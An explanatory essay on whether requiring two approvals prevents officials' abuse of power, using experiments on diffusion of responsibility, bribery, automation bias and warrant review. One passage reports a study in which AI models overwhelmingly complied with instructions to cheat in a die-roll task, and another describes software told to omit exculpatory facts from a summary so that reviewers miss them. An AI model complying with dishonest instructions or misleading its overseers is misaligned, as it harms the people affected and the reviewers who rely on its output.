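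Campos-Mercade also reanalysed 80 bystander studies. In 48 of them, the person in need was more likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander, although each group member was usually less likely to help than someone alone. The lone bystander was the more likely source of help mainly in studies where at least 80 percent of people helped when alone. But Campos-Mercade warns that some of this pattern would arise by chance, because the rate at which people helped when alone appears on both sides of the comparison.

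At the tax authority, then, the lawyer is most likely to leave a refusal to someone else when he respects his colleagues. He has nobody to leave it to if he knows that the head of enforcement is behind the abuse, or if he signs last and sees that everyone else has approved. He can still hope that somebody else will refuse if the officials sign at the same time, or if he signs first and expects a careful auditor to look at the file after him.

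### Giving the order to a machine

An official who uses AI may also feel less responsible because the software does part of the work. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people rolled a die privately and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 percent were honest when they gave a machine an exact rule for what to report. About half were honest when they trained the machine by choosing examples, and about 15 percent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

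The last figure partly reflects the study's definition of cheating, which included any setting other than full accuracy. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead. The vaguer methods let people profit from cheating without telling the machine how to cheat. Similarly, two officials at the tax authority might refuse to approve an order against the newspaper's donors but approve an instruction to "recover as much as possible from high-risk taxpayers" without asking whom the software would choose.

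In another part of their research, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language, and found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people to. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, despite a financial incentive to comply. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly complied. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

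Newer models have replaced those four and may refuse more often. Even so, a government that replaces the clerks who carry out its orders with software may lose the kind of refusals that people gave in the experiments. Only one person gave each set of instructions, so the experiments cannot show whether having a co-approver and using a machine would together weaken an official's sense of responsibility more than either does alone.

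### From students to officials

The sums in these experiments were small. Köbis and colleagues paid a few cents for each die roll, and the students in the other studies could gain or lose a few euros. A shopkeeper whose bank account is frozen can lose her home, and an official who would cheat a stranger out of €7 might still refuse to freeze her account. But he may also have far more than €10 to gain from pleasing a minister. The experiments are therefore better evidence that sharing a decision can change people's behaviour than of how much it would do so in a government office.

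Secrecy also matters. Falk and colleagues paid their student subjects in sealed envelopes, so the people handing out the money didn't know what anyone had earned. The experiment therefore isolated the effect on conscience from the fear of being found out. A lawyer who signs a freezing order may worry about a later inquiry, and that worry could outweigh any comfort he takes from his colleague's signature. If the approvals stay secret, his position is closer to the students'.

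Officials also make the same kind of decision many times. In the second round of the charity experiment, the share of selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. The group members had just learned that somebody had destroyed their first donation. Experience could have a different effect under a unanimity rule, since an official who once stopped an abusive order would know that his refusal had worked. But an official who has watched a careful colleague catch every bad file might learn to rely on her to refuse.

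Professional standards may protect against some of this. Campos-Mercade cites an experiment by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir (2017), who asked people whether to donate toward leprosy surgery in India and did not find that those in groups donated less often. They suggested that strong social norms can prevent diffusion. Such norms might also protect lawyers in a legal branch that treats an improper signature as a disgrace. But norms can also push officials to sign, as in an office where refusing counts as disloyalty, and none of the students had a superior who could punish them for saying no.

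## Whether a required second approval reduces abuse

An official may be more willing to approve an abuse when sharing the decision with another, partly because sharing it eases guilt. Abuse can still become rarer, because both officials must approve it. Whether it does depends on how much more willing each official becomes and how often the two make the same decision.

### Two vetoes

Suppose a minister wants to freeze the accounts of donors to the opposition newspaper, and an official deciding alone would approve such an order with probability *p*. If the tax authority requires approval from two such officials and they decide independently, both approve with probability *p*². With *p* = 0.3, 9 percent of the abusive orders go out instead of 30 percent.

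Colleagues seldom decide independently. Let *r* be the correlation between their answers, which is 0 if one official's answer gives no clue to the other's and 1 if the two always agree. Counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, each answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of the two answers is the chance that both approve minus *p*². Since the correlation is the covariance divided by the variance,

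chance that both approve = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

If each official approves an order with probability *p* = 0.3 and the correlation between their decisions is *r* = 0.5, the probability that both approve is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. The second official stops a fraction (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*) of the orders that a single official would have approved, which is 70 percent if the two decide independently but only 35 percent if *r* is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, as with Hamilton's "artful leader" and the colleagues who follow him, the second official stops none of them.

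Two officials can give correlated answers even if they have never met. Suppose half of the minister's orders look so innocent that each official independently approves 60 percent of them, and the other half are so crude that neither official approves any. Each official approves 30 percent of all the orders, as before. But both approve 36 percent of the innocent-looking half, which is 18 percent of the total, twice the 9 percent we would get by multiplying their overall approval rates. The correlation is about 0.43, and it comes entirely from differences between the orders. Two officials who rely on the same misleading summary would also give correlated answers.

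### The break-even point

Now suppose that sharing the decision raises each official's probability of approving from *p* to *q*. If the two decide independently, the second approval reduces abuse only if *q*² is less than *p*, or in other words if

*q* < √*p*.

An official who would approve 30 percent of abusive orders alone can therefore become willing to approve almost 55 percent before two officials do worse than one. Correlation lowers this limit. The break-even value of *q* then solves (1 − *r*)*q*² + *rq* = *p*, which gives the following results for *p* = 0.3:

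| Correlation | Orders that go out if each official still approves 30% | Break-even approval rate for each official |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 36% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

Correlation between officials' decisions matters most when officials are nearly always honest. If a single official would approve 1 percent of abusive orders, requiring two independent approvals would let more of these orders through only if each official became more than ten times as likely to approve one. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, less than a doubling is enough.

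### Two people dividing money

The 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang allows a direct test because one version had a single decider and another had two. A person deciding alone could take $6 and leave an anonymous recipient $1, or give both of them $5. According to Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), 74 percent chose the equal split.

In the other version, two deciders chose at the same time without communicating. They received $6 each and the recipient $1 only if both chose that division. If either chose the fair division, all three people received $5 each. In its survey of such experiments, *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016) reports that 26.3 percent of people deciding alone chose the unfair division (5 of 19), compared with 65 percent of those with a partner (13 of 20).

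Among deciders with partners, 65 percent chose the unfair division. If the experimenters paired them at random, both partners would choose it in 0.65², or about 42 percent, of cases, which is about 1.6 times the 26.3 percent rate for people deciding alone. For the second person's veto to make the unfair outcome less common, fewer than √0.263, or about 51 percent, of the deciders with partners would have had to choose it.

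With so few people, that conclusion is shaky. A 95 percent confidence interval around 13 out of 20 runs from roughly 43 to 82 percent, so the true rate could lie below the break-even point. Regner repeated both versions in Jena, Germany, and also ran a trust version with an extra first stage. In that stage, the recipient chose between a safe but low payment for everyone and leaving the division to one or two others, who could then reward or exploit his trust. Everyone played a second round, in which many people changed roles. The table gives the share of unfair choices and the share of unfair outcomes that random pairing would produce:

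| Experiment | One decider | Break-even | Each of two deciders | Expected unfair outcomes with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 26% | 51% | 65% | 42% |
| Regner, simple division, first round | 33% | 58% | 60% | 36% |
| Regner, simple division, second round | 40% | 63% | 60% | 36% |
| Regner, trust version, first round | 6% | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| Regner, trust version, second round | 19% | 43% | 45% | 20% |

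In the simple division, two deciders did slightly worse than one in the first round and slightly better in the second, which amounts to no difference. In the trust version, the second veto looks much worse in the first round, but the low figure for single deciders comes from one unfair choice among 16 people, and the gap nearly disappears in the second round. Regner relies mainly on the first round because people's experience in it may have affected how they played the second.

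In the first round of the trust version, nearly everyone who decided alone chose fairly, but almost half of a separate group with partners did not. If officials respond similarly, a tax authority cannot assume that lawyers who are strict when deciding alone will be as strict when they share the decision.

Kindness to their partners may also help explain the high rate among paired deciders, because an unfair division gave the partner an extra dollar too. The experiment by Behnk and colleagues in Spain is evidence against this being the main explanation, because senders were no more willing to mislead a receiver when their partner merely shared the money.

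In that experiment, Behnk and colleagues found that pairs in which either partner could veto the harmful message sent it 29 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for single senders. If partners chose independently, each must have been willing to send it about 54 percent of the time, well below the 66 percent at which pairs would have sent it as often as single senders.

### Bribery with two officials

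The four-eyes principle was a standard recommendation against corruption long before anyone tested it. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, notes that it was one of the most prominent measures on anti-corruption lists published by Transparency International, the OECD and several national fiscal authorities, but he found no theoretical analysis of it and no evidence that it worked. He ran a bribery game with 192 subjects in Munich, using neutral language that never mentioned corruption.

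In each of ten rounds, a briber could offer an official up to 12 units, each worth 5 euro cents. If the official rejected the offer, she kept the amount offered and the public received twice that amount. If she accepted, she received three times the amount offered and then decided whether to deliver the favour. Delivering it cost her 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. If she kept the bribe and delivered nothing, the public lost 4. In most sessions "the public" meant four other participants, and in two it meant a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

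Other subjects played a version in which two officials had to agree. They first decided separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's answers and decided again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they still couldn't agree, the less corrupt option took effect, so either official could block the more corrupt one. The same people stayed together for all ten rounds.

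A corrupt deal counted as successful only if the officials accepted the bribe and delivered the favour. That happened in 25 percent of possible deals with one official. With two, it happened in 47 percent when each received the full tripled bribe, and in 42 percent when they split the bribe and the cost of the favour. Both increases were statistically significant.

Schikora recorded the officials' first answers, which makes it possible to distinguish willingness from persuasion. When each official received the full bribe, both initially chose to grant the favour in about 24 percent of the deals, almost exactly the success rate with one official. They disagreed at first in another 32 percent, and nearly three quarters of those disagreements ended with the favour delivered. When they split the bribe, both initially chose to grant the favour in 22 percent of the deals, and just over half of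 the initial disagreements ended with it delivered. If the first answers had been final, the second official would have made little difference in either direction, so the rise in corruption came from officials who could have vetoed the favour but gave in.

That inference needs some caution, because officials who knew they could still change their minds may have answered differently from officials giving a final answer. But the officials' messages also support it. Schikora sorted 132 statements from their conversations and found that 56 percent argued for a strategy that would earn more from the briber, either by rewarding him now or by withholding the favour until he paid more. Only about 12 percent mentioned the harm to others. In more than three quarters of the conversations where someone mentioned that harm, a statement in favour of cooperating with the briber followed.

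Schikora concludes that groups are better than individuals at working out what will be profitable in the long run. Pairs delivered the favour more often after large bribes and slightly less often after small ones, so the briber learned to offer more.

Schikora's measure of corruption counted an official who took the bribe and gave nothing in return as a failure of corruption, although she had behaved dishonestly too. Schikora found no significant difference between single officials and pairs in whether they accepted bribes, but pairs were more likely to deliver the favour afterwards. This hurt the public, because a delivered favour cost it six times as much as a bribe with no favour in return.

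### Why the experiments disagree

A study in China and Germany by Björn Frank, Sha Li, Christoph Bühren and Haiying Qin (2015) also counts against the four-eyes principle. They compared individual bribers and officials with groups of three on each side, whose members could talk to each other but had to agree on one decision. According to Horten's summary in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018), the groups were no less corrupt. Because the bribers also acted in groups, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding officials.

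Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required a second approval on the briber's side instead. Two people who could not communicate both had to agree before a bribe could go to the official. The requirement made no difference when people played the game once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

If the true effect was close to zero, even the finding of no difference implies that requiring a second approval made individuals more willing to take part in abuse. Suppose that a single briber would have paid half the time. If two people decide independently and both must agree, each has to agree about 71 percent of the time to produce the same number of bribes.

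Communication is the most obvious difference between these experiments, and Horten tested its effect in a student seminar project at the University of Passau. Of 177 participants, one third played firms that could offer a bribe to two officials. The bribe took effect only if both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. On average, individual officials accepted 50 percent of the bribes without the chat and 52 percent with it, but the share accepted by both officials was 25 percent without the chat and 41 percent with it.

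In the formula, talking left *p* unchanged and raised *r* from about zero to almost 0.6, which made it more likely that both officials would accept a bribe. Officials who talked also rejected bribes together more often, but that gave the public no extra protection, because under a unanimity rule a single rejection would have been enough.

The evidence is weak, however. Participants received snacks instead of cash, and the harm to society was that the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper for each successful bribe. The same people made decisions in five rounds, so the 178 bribes were not independent observations. Horten also did not test a single official deciding alone. If a single official would also have accepted half of the bribes, requiring two would still have let fewer through, even when the two could talk.

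Communication cannot be the whole explanation either, because the deciders in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment never spoke and still seem to have exceeded the break-even rate. Approvers who cannot talk find it harder to coordinate their answers, but each can still feel less responsible. Conversation can also improve behaviour. Behnk and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Taya Cohen and others in which groups lied more than individuals when they knew in advance what the other side would do, but less than individuals when they did not. This fits Schikora's view that groups are good at seeing what is profitable, and suggests that a group may be honest when the profit from dishonesty is uncertain.

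Repetition had opposite effects in the two bribery experiments that used it most clearly. In Munich, an official who delivered a favour could hope for a larger bribe from the same person in the next round, and her partner could point this out. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's paired bribers could not discuss such plans. Their result may have occurred because a willing briber whose partner refused had no way to persuade him and eventually stopped trying. The tax authority is closer to the Munich conditions, because the head of enforcement and the lawyer work together for years and can talk whenever they like.

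The officials in Schikora's and Horten's experiments also stood to profit from the corrupt deals they could veto. This is a fair model of a department in which everyone takes a share of the bribes, but not of a lawyer who gains nothing when a shopkeeper loses access to her money. When Schikora made officials split the bribe, corruption fell only from 47 to 42 percent, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Bribers responded to the split by raising their average offer from 3.58 to 4.15 units, which may have hidden part of its effect. Halving an official's profit is also a much smaller change than removing it.

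### When a colleague refuses

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the 1960s provide the most striking evidence that a second person can prevent harm. An experimenter ordered volunteers to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version Milgram used as his baseline in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

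In another version, two more actors sat beside the subject and posed as fellow volunteers. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 subjects continued to the end. The experiment went on after the actors refused, because the experimenter told the subject to carry on alone, but their refusals seem to have made it much easier for him to refuse too.

Milgram also ran a version with two experimenters of equal authority. At 150 volts, when the man first protested strongly, one experimenter ordered the subject to continue and the other told him to stop. None of the 20 subjects reached 450 volts, and 18 stopped at the point where the experimenters disagreed.

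The presence of other people did not always help. When a supposed fellow volunteer pressed the switch and the subject performed only a supporting task, 37 of 40 subjects continued to the end. The other person's actions mattered more than the number of people involved.

Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied Milgram's archive, has argued that many subjects suspected the shocks were fake. That would make the baseline a poor measure of how readily people obey, although suspicion alone does not easily explain why obedience differed so much between versions of the experiment.

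Milgram's two experimenters resemble joint authorization most closely. Their disagreement ended in a refusal, while most of the disagreements in Munich ended in corruption. One likely reason is that the Munich officials earned extra from corruption, while Milgram's subjects earned nothing extra by continuing. Another is that the experimenters argued in front of the person who had to carry out the order, while the officials settled their differences privately and then acted together.

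Open disagreement could help a tax authority in the same way if clerks carry out its orders. If the head of enforcement approves an order and the lawyer refuses, a clerk has a good reason to do nothing, even if somebody claims that the rule does not apply this time. Software would hold back the order only if its designers programmed it to require both approvals and nobody can override that requirement.

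### When the second approver helps

The calculation so far has assumed that both officials are responding to somebody else's abusive order. If the head of enforcement is himself the abuser, he always approves it. All his orders would go through if only his approval were needed, but requiring the lawyer's approval as well lets through only the fraction *q* that the lawyer approves. Even a careless lawyer who approves 80 percent stops one in five. The second approval can then increase abuse only if it leads the head of enforcement to attempt more of it, perhaps because he expects to share the blame. To cancel out the benefit, he would have to attempt 25 percent more abuses if the lawyer approves 80 percent of them, and twice as many if the lawyer approves half.

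This favourable result depends on the head of enforcement being unable to replace the lawyer. Suppose that each lawyer in the branch has a 30 percent chance of approving an abusive freeze, independently of the others, and that the head of enforcement can take a refused order to the next one. The freeze still needs two signatures, but any one of the lawyers can provide the second. With three lawyers available, the head of enforcement's chance of finding one who approves is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. With ten, it is about 97 percent.

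The second approval is therefore independent only if the lawyer forms his own view of the evidence before the head of enforcement can influence him, and if a refusal is final unless the facts change. However, keeping the officials apart means the lawyer may misunderstand a lawful order that his colleague could have explained in a minute. An authority could let him ask questions about the file without letting the head of enforcement bargain over his decision, although this limit is hard to enforce.

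It also matters whether the second approver shares in the gain, but keeping him from profiting directly does not always prevent abuse. Behnk and colleagues mention an experiment by Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig in which groups lied more than individuals about the roll of a die, even when each member's pay depended only on his own report. But members could still profit from their own lies, and they could talk with the group before reporting. An approver with nothing to gain from the abuse has less reason to look for encouragement from others.

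Officials can share in the gain without taking bribes. If the minister rewards the whole enforcement team for the number of accounts it freezes, a lawyer on that team benefits from each order he approves. He also benefits from approving orders if the head of enforcement writes his annual appraisal and marks him down for being difficult. Such a lawyer can veto an order, but doing so reduces his reward or hurts his appraisal. The shopkeeper is better protected by a lawyer whose salary and appraisal are the same whether he signs or refuses.

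## How carefully a second reviewer checks an automated recommendation

Even a lawyer who gains nothing by signing protects the shopkeeper only if he reads the file. He may unknowingly approve an abusive freeze because he expects the software or his colleague to have caught any problem.

An official who jointly approves an AI recommendation is exposed to two tendencies that psychologists call automation bias and social loafing. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, and social loafing is the tendency to make less effort on a task when other people share it. An abuser who knows this can rely on both to weaken the review.

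### Two people watching a machine

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation and distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, a pilot fails to respond to a problem because the automation did not point it out. In a commission error, he follows an automated instruction even though other information contradicts it. The lawyer would make an omission error if the software did not warn him that the evidence was three years out of date and he therefore missed it. He would make a commission error if he approved the freeze because the software rated the shopkeeper high-risk, even though bank statements in the file showed that she had declared everything.

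Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make each kind of error. If a person alone misses 40 percent of faults, two people who check independently and equally carefully should both miss only 16 percent. Equal error rates therefore suggest that crew members checked less carefully, overlooked the same things, or failed to act on what one of them had noticed.

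Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them. This may be because an instruction reminds people to check the machine, and they get no such reminder when it fails to alert them.

An automated aid can improve people's accuracy overall. In a related experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, participants with an aid responded with 88.67 percent accuracy, compared with 83.68 percent for those without one. But the aid also caused people to miss events that it failed to report. The machine's output is likely to be wrong or incomplete when the order comes from an abuser, so an aid that improves the average decision could still make abuse easier.

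### Less checking with a partner

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin, tested social loafing more directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant control room. One task was to monitor and cross-check an automated process that rarely failed. Some participants were solely responsible for the monitoring, and others shared it.

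*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment with 46 participants in three groups. The first group worked alone. The second was told that a crewmate would monitor the same process in parallel. The third was told this too, and also that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and report it back. The second group cross-checked the automation significantly less than the other two and was more likely to miss unexpected failures. Cymek studied the same questions in two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018).

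Two officials can catch more bad orders than one even if each checks less carefully. Suppose an official checking alone catches 80 of every 100 bad orders and misses 20. Two officials who check independently and just as carefully would miss only 4. If sharing the work lowers each official's catch rate to 60 percent, together they would miss 16, so they would lose most of the benefit of the second check. They would do worse than a single official only if each caught fewer than about 55 percent.

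The third group's results suggest that people check more when they expect someone to look at their individual work. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found less support for this among airline pilots. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

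Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing information they had expected to see. Similarly, a lawyer could sincerely tell an inquiry that he remembered seeing evidence that was never in the file.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a joint or "primed" check, the first nurse might show the second nurse the syringe and ask, "Ten milligrams, right?"

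A systematic review by Alain Koyama and colleagues, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2020, found little evidence for double-checking, despite how common the practice is. Of the 13 studies they reviewed, they rated only three as good. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses double-checked. Few of the 13 distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the review could not establish how much independence helps.

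Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. When the hospital required a double check, nurses usually did one, but they almost never checked independently of each other, and the checks were not associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway, but the difference also fits the idea that nurses can come to do compulsory checks out of habit.

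When two tax officials go through a file together, each one's reading influences the other's. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires separate verification, which limits that influence, but the same misleading evidence can still deceive both reviewers.

### Britain's double lock

Researchers can count missed errors in experiments and hospital studies because somebody knows the right answer. In government, outsiders usually see only how often the second reviewer refuses.

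In Britain, the most intrusive surveillance warrants require two approvals. A minister usually decides first, but a senior police officer decides on police hacking. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office calls this the "double lock". In urgent cases, such as an immediate threat to life, the commissioner may review the warrant after it is issued and can quash it.

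IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 13 refusals in that year:

| Request | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting particular communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking particular devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Holding bulk sets of personal data | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |

Commissioners refused 9 of the 6,095 requests in the first two rows, or about one in 680. Counting only refusals misses most of their visible influence, because they also asked for clarification from outside their office in 93 cases across all types of application. In most of these, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application so that the commissioner could approve it.

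Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, says the applications show a consistently high understanding of the law. He is well placed to know, but he leads the commissioners whose work is in question and has an interest in showing that the system works. Cuts at his office could also reduce scrutiny. Its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4 percent, and it had recently reduced both the number of judicial commissioners and the days they work.

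Canada has a similar arrangement for some intelligence activities. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that Intelligence Commissioner Simon Noël received 14 ministerial authorizations in 2025, approving 13 fully and one in part. He asks whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable, so he may approve an authorization he would not have granted himself. Even a very attentive reviewer will seldom refuse under this test, so readers can learn more about how carefully he reviews from his reasons than from his approval rate. In the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report*, Noël says his decisions give Canadians a clearer understanding of how the agencies conduct these activities and who oversees them.

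### Three minutes in Utah

American police usually need a judge's approval before searching a home or phone. An officer swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, or reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The officer has no vote, but the judge can veto the search as a second approver could.

In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed 33,465 electronic warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers in Utah submitted to nearly 120 judges and magistrates between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved over 93 percent on first submission and 98 percent eventually, excluding applications that officers withdrew. Officers submitted one application seventeen times.

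The electronic system also recorded when a judge opened and decided each application. The median time between the two was about three minutes, and one in ten approvals took less than a minute. These figures are upper limits on reading time, since they include filling in the warrant and any interruptions.

The median approved affidavit was 979 words long, which would take just over four minutes to read at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute, although judges probably read faster. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the approved affidavits. They found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (*r* = 0.069).

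Judges who heard about these results suggested that simple cases explained them. Applications to test the blood of suspected drunk drivers, for example, follow a standard form, and judges approved them in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds. But excluding these applications raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding resubmissions and nearly identical applications did not change the general pattern either.

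Denials took a median of almost seven minutes, longer than approvals. In principle they could be quicker, because a judge can deny an application at the first missing requirement but has to check all of them before approving it. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Doubtful cases may also take more thought.

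They then read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants. Most seemed justified, but several had very thin grounds or allowed too broad a search. One had almost 2,700 words of detailed reasons for a night-time search without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another, approved in 39 seconds, authorized police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, without identifying the phone's owner.

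That mistake was probably harmless. The study is limited because the state did not keep the text of denied applications, and nobody knows what share of all applications deserved approval. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had inaccuracies and problems with its methods. Even so, the examples show that a trained judge with no stake in the case can approve a document without noticing an obvious gap in it.

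Judges also get little feedback on the searches they approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no sign that Utah's courts encourage judges to check whether those searches turned up anything. Defendants can challenge a search later, but in an older study of 7,500 cases in three other states, they got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69 percent. A judge may therefore never learn that an application they approved was weak.

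### What a low refusal rate can mean

Suppose officials submit 1,000 requests and the reviewer refuses 10. Perhaps only 10 were improper and she caught them all, or perhaps 100 were improper and she caught 10 and approved 90. The refusal rate is 1 percent either way because, assuming she never refuses a proper request, it equals the share of requests that are improper multiplied by the share of those she catches.

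These two quantities also affect each other. If officials know that the reviewer reads everything, they will send her fewer bad requests, and her refusal rate may fall close to zero because the requests she deters never appear in the statistics. But a reviewer who signs everything also has a refusal rate of zero. Officials may also learn which phrases satisfy a careful reviewer and copy them into weak applications.

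Comparing reviewers can help distinguish these explanations. In Utah, some judges approved nearly every application while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80 percent. Judges usually took applications in shifts, so judges in the same district should have seen a fairly similar mix over time. If the applications were equally good, either the strict judges were refusing proper ones or the lenient judges were approving improper ones.

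The mix was not entirely random, however. Police officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they often held an application until a more favourable judge was on duty. If they did this mainly with weak applications, lenient judges received worse cases than strict ones and still approved a larger share, so the approval rates understate the difference in strictness. Officers who choose their judge this way also weaken the veto, much as the head of enforcement would by taking a refused order to another lawyer.

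In Utah, the refusals and the differences between judges show that some judges exercised judgement, but the review times show that many approvals involved little reading. The British figures are harder to interpret. The 93 requests for clarification are evidence that commissioners read at least some applications closely, but they do not show how many faults the commissioners missed. An authority could estimate that number only by having someone else re-examine a sample of approved files or by including test files with known faults, as the experimenters in Berlin did when they made the automation fail.

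### Two reviewers and one summary

An AI system can give two officials the same blind spot. Suppose the tax authority's software reduces each file to a one-page summary, and in 10 percent of bad orders the summary leaves out the fact that should stop the freeze. When the summary includes that fact, each official independently overlooks it 20 percent of the time. The share of bad orders that gets through depends on who reads what:

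| Who checks | Bad orders that go out |
|---|---|
| One official reads the summary | 28% |
| Two officials read the summary | 13.6% |
| One reads the summary, the other the original file | 5.6% |

The last row assumes that the second official also overlooks the fact in the original file 20 percent of the time. Even if he overlooked it 40 percent of the time, 11.2 percent of bad orders would go out, fewer than if both officials read the summary. Adding more readers of the summary could not bring the figure below 10 percent, because none of them could see what it left out. In the correlation formula for two approvals, the shared summary raises *r*.

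The 10 percent figure is an assumption about accidental omissions. If the head of enforcement controls the software's instructions, he can tell it to summarise only the evidence of hidden income and leave out the shopkeeper's donations to the opposition newspaper. The lawyer could then check every statement in the summary, find them all true, and still not discover why his colleague wanted the freeze.

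Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) now oversees the AI tools that agencies use to support their applications for surveillance powers, including systems that generate text. In late 2024 it also started exploring AI for its own work, and said that it would keep a human in the loop and not outsource its decisions. That commitment does not cover what the human reads, and a commissioner who makes every decision personally but works from a machine's summary still depends on the machine for the facts.

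Giving the lawyer the original file is not enough if he has no time to read it. A 200-page file at 250 words a page would take about three and a half hours at the average adult reading speed. In ten minutes, he could check a few important claims in the summary against the documents behind them. That might expose invented evidence, but he would probably miss anything left out of the summary.

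## How observers and courts blame the members of a group

Suppose the lawyer misses the problem in the file, the freeze goes out, and a newspaper later reveals that the tax authority targeted the shopkeeper for her politics. If the authority keeps its approvals secret, people who want to hold someone to account will not know who agreed to the freeze. Publishing a signed record of the approvals would tell them, but they may still disagree about how much blame each approver deserves.

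### When outsiders cannot see who decided

The political scientist Margit Tavits studied the first obstacle in *Clarity of Responsibility and Corruption* (2007). She rated how easily voters in different democracies could tell who was responsible for government policy, based on factors such as whether the government had a majority, how long cabinets lasted, the number of parties and the opposition's influence. A long-lived majority government scores high because it cannot plausibly blame anyone else. Countries with clearer responsibility had less corruption, according to international ratings.

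We would expect this if voters remove corrupt politicians more readily when they know whom to blame. But a correlation between countries fits other explanations too. Corruption scandals can break up large parties, in which case corruption makes responsibility less clear. Ministers in short-lived cabinets may also steal more because they expect to lose office soon, whoever gets the blame. The index also does not measure joint authorization, since a one-party government can require three signatures for a payment and a coalition can let one minister sign alone.

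In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson had groups of five people divide a sum of money between themselves and about 20 recipients. One of the five proposed a division, and all five then voted on it, with some members having more votes than others. Each recipient could then assign up to 30 deduction points to the five, at no cost to the recipient.

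When the five kept most of the money, recipients who knew neither the proposer nor the voting weights used 26.7 punishment points on average, those who knew only the weights used 27.1, and those who knew both used 29.2. The differences were not statistically significant. Recipients who did not know whom to blame punished almost as much as the others, but spread their points roughly at random.

The points were free and most recipients used nearly all of them, so the experiment could hardly have shown a large effect of information on total punishment. It suggests that secrecy can protect the guilty without reducing anger, because innocent members of the group receive some of the punishment. A criminal court cannot spread punishment like this because it has to establish what each defendant did.

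### Punishing the vote that settled it

In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) studied how people blame voters when everyone can see each vote. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of six, each with three voters and three receivers. The voters chose by majority between an equal division, which gave everyone 5 points, and an unequal one, which gave each voter 9 and each receiver 1. They voted one after another. A randomly selected receiver could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points in total from the voters, split among them however the receiver chose. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs.

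Receivers decided in advance how they would respond to every possible sequence of votes. These are the average deductions when the unequal division won:

| Votes, in order | First voter | Second voter | Third voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 | 4.21 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 4.04 |
| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 | 4.14 |
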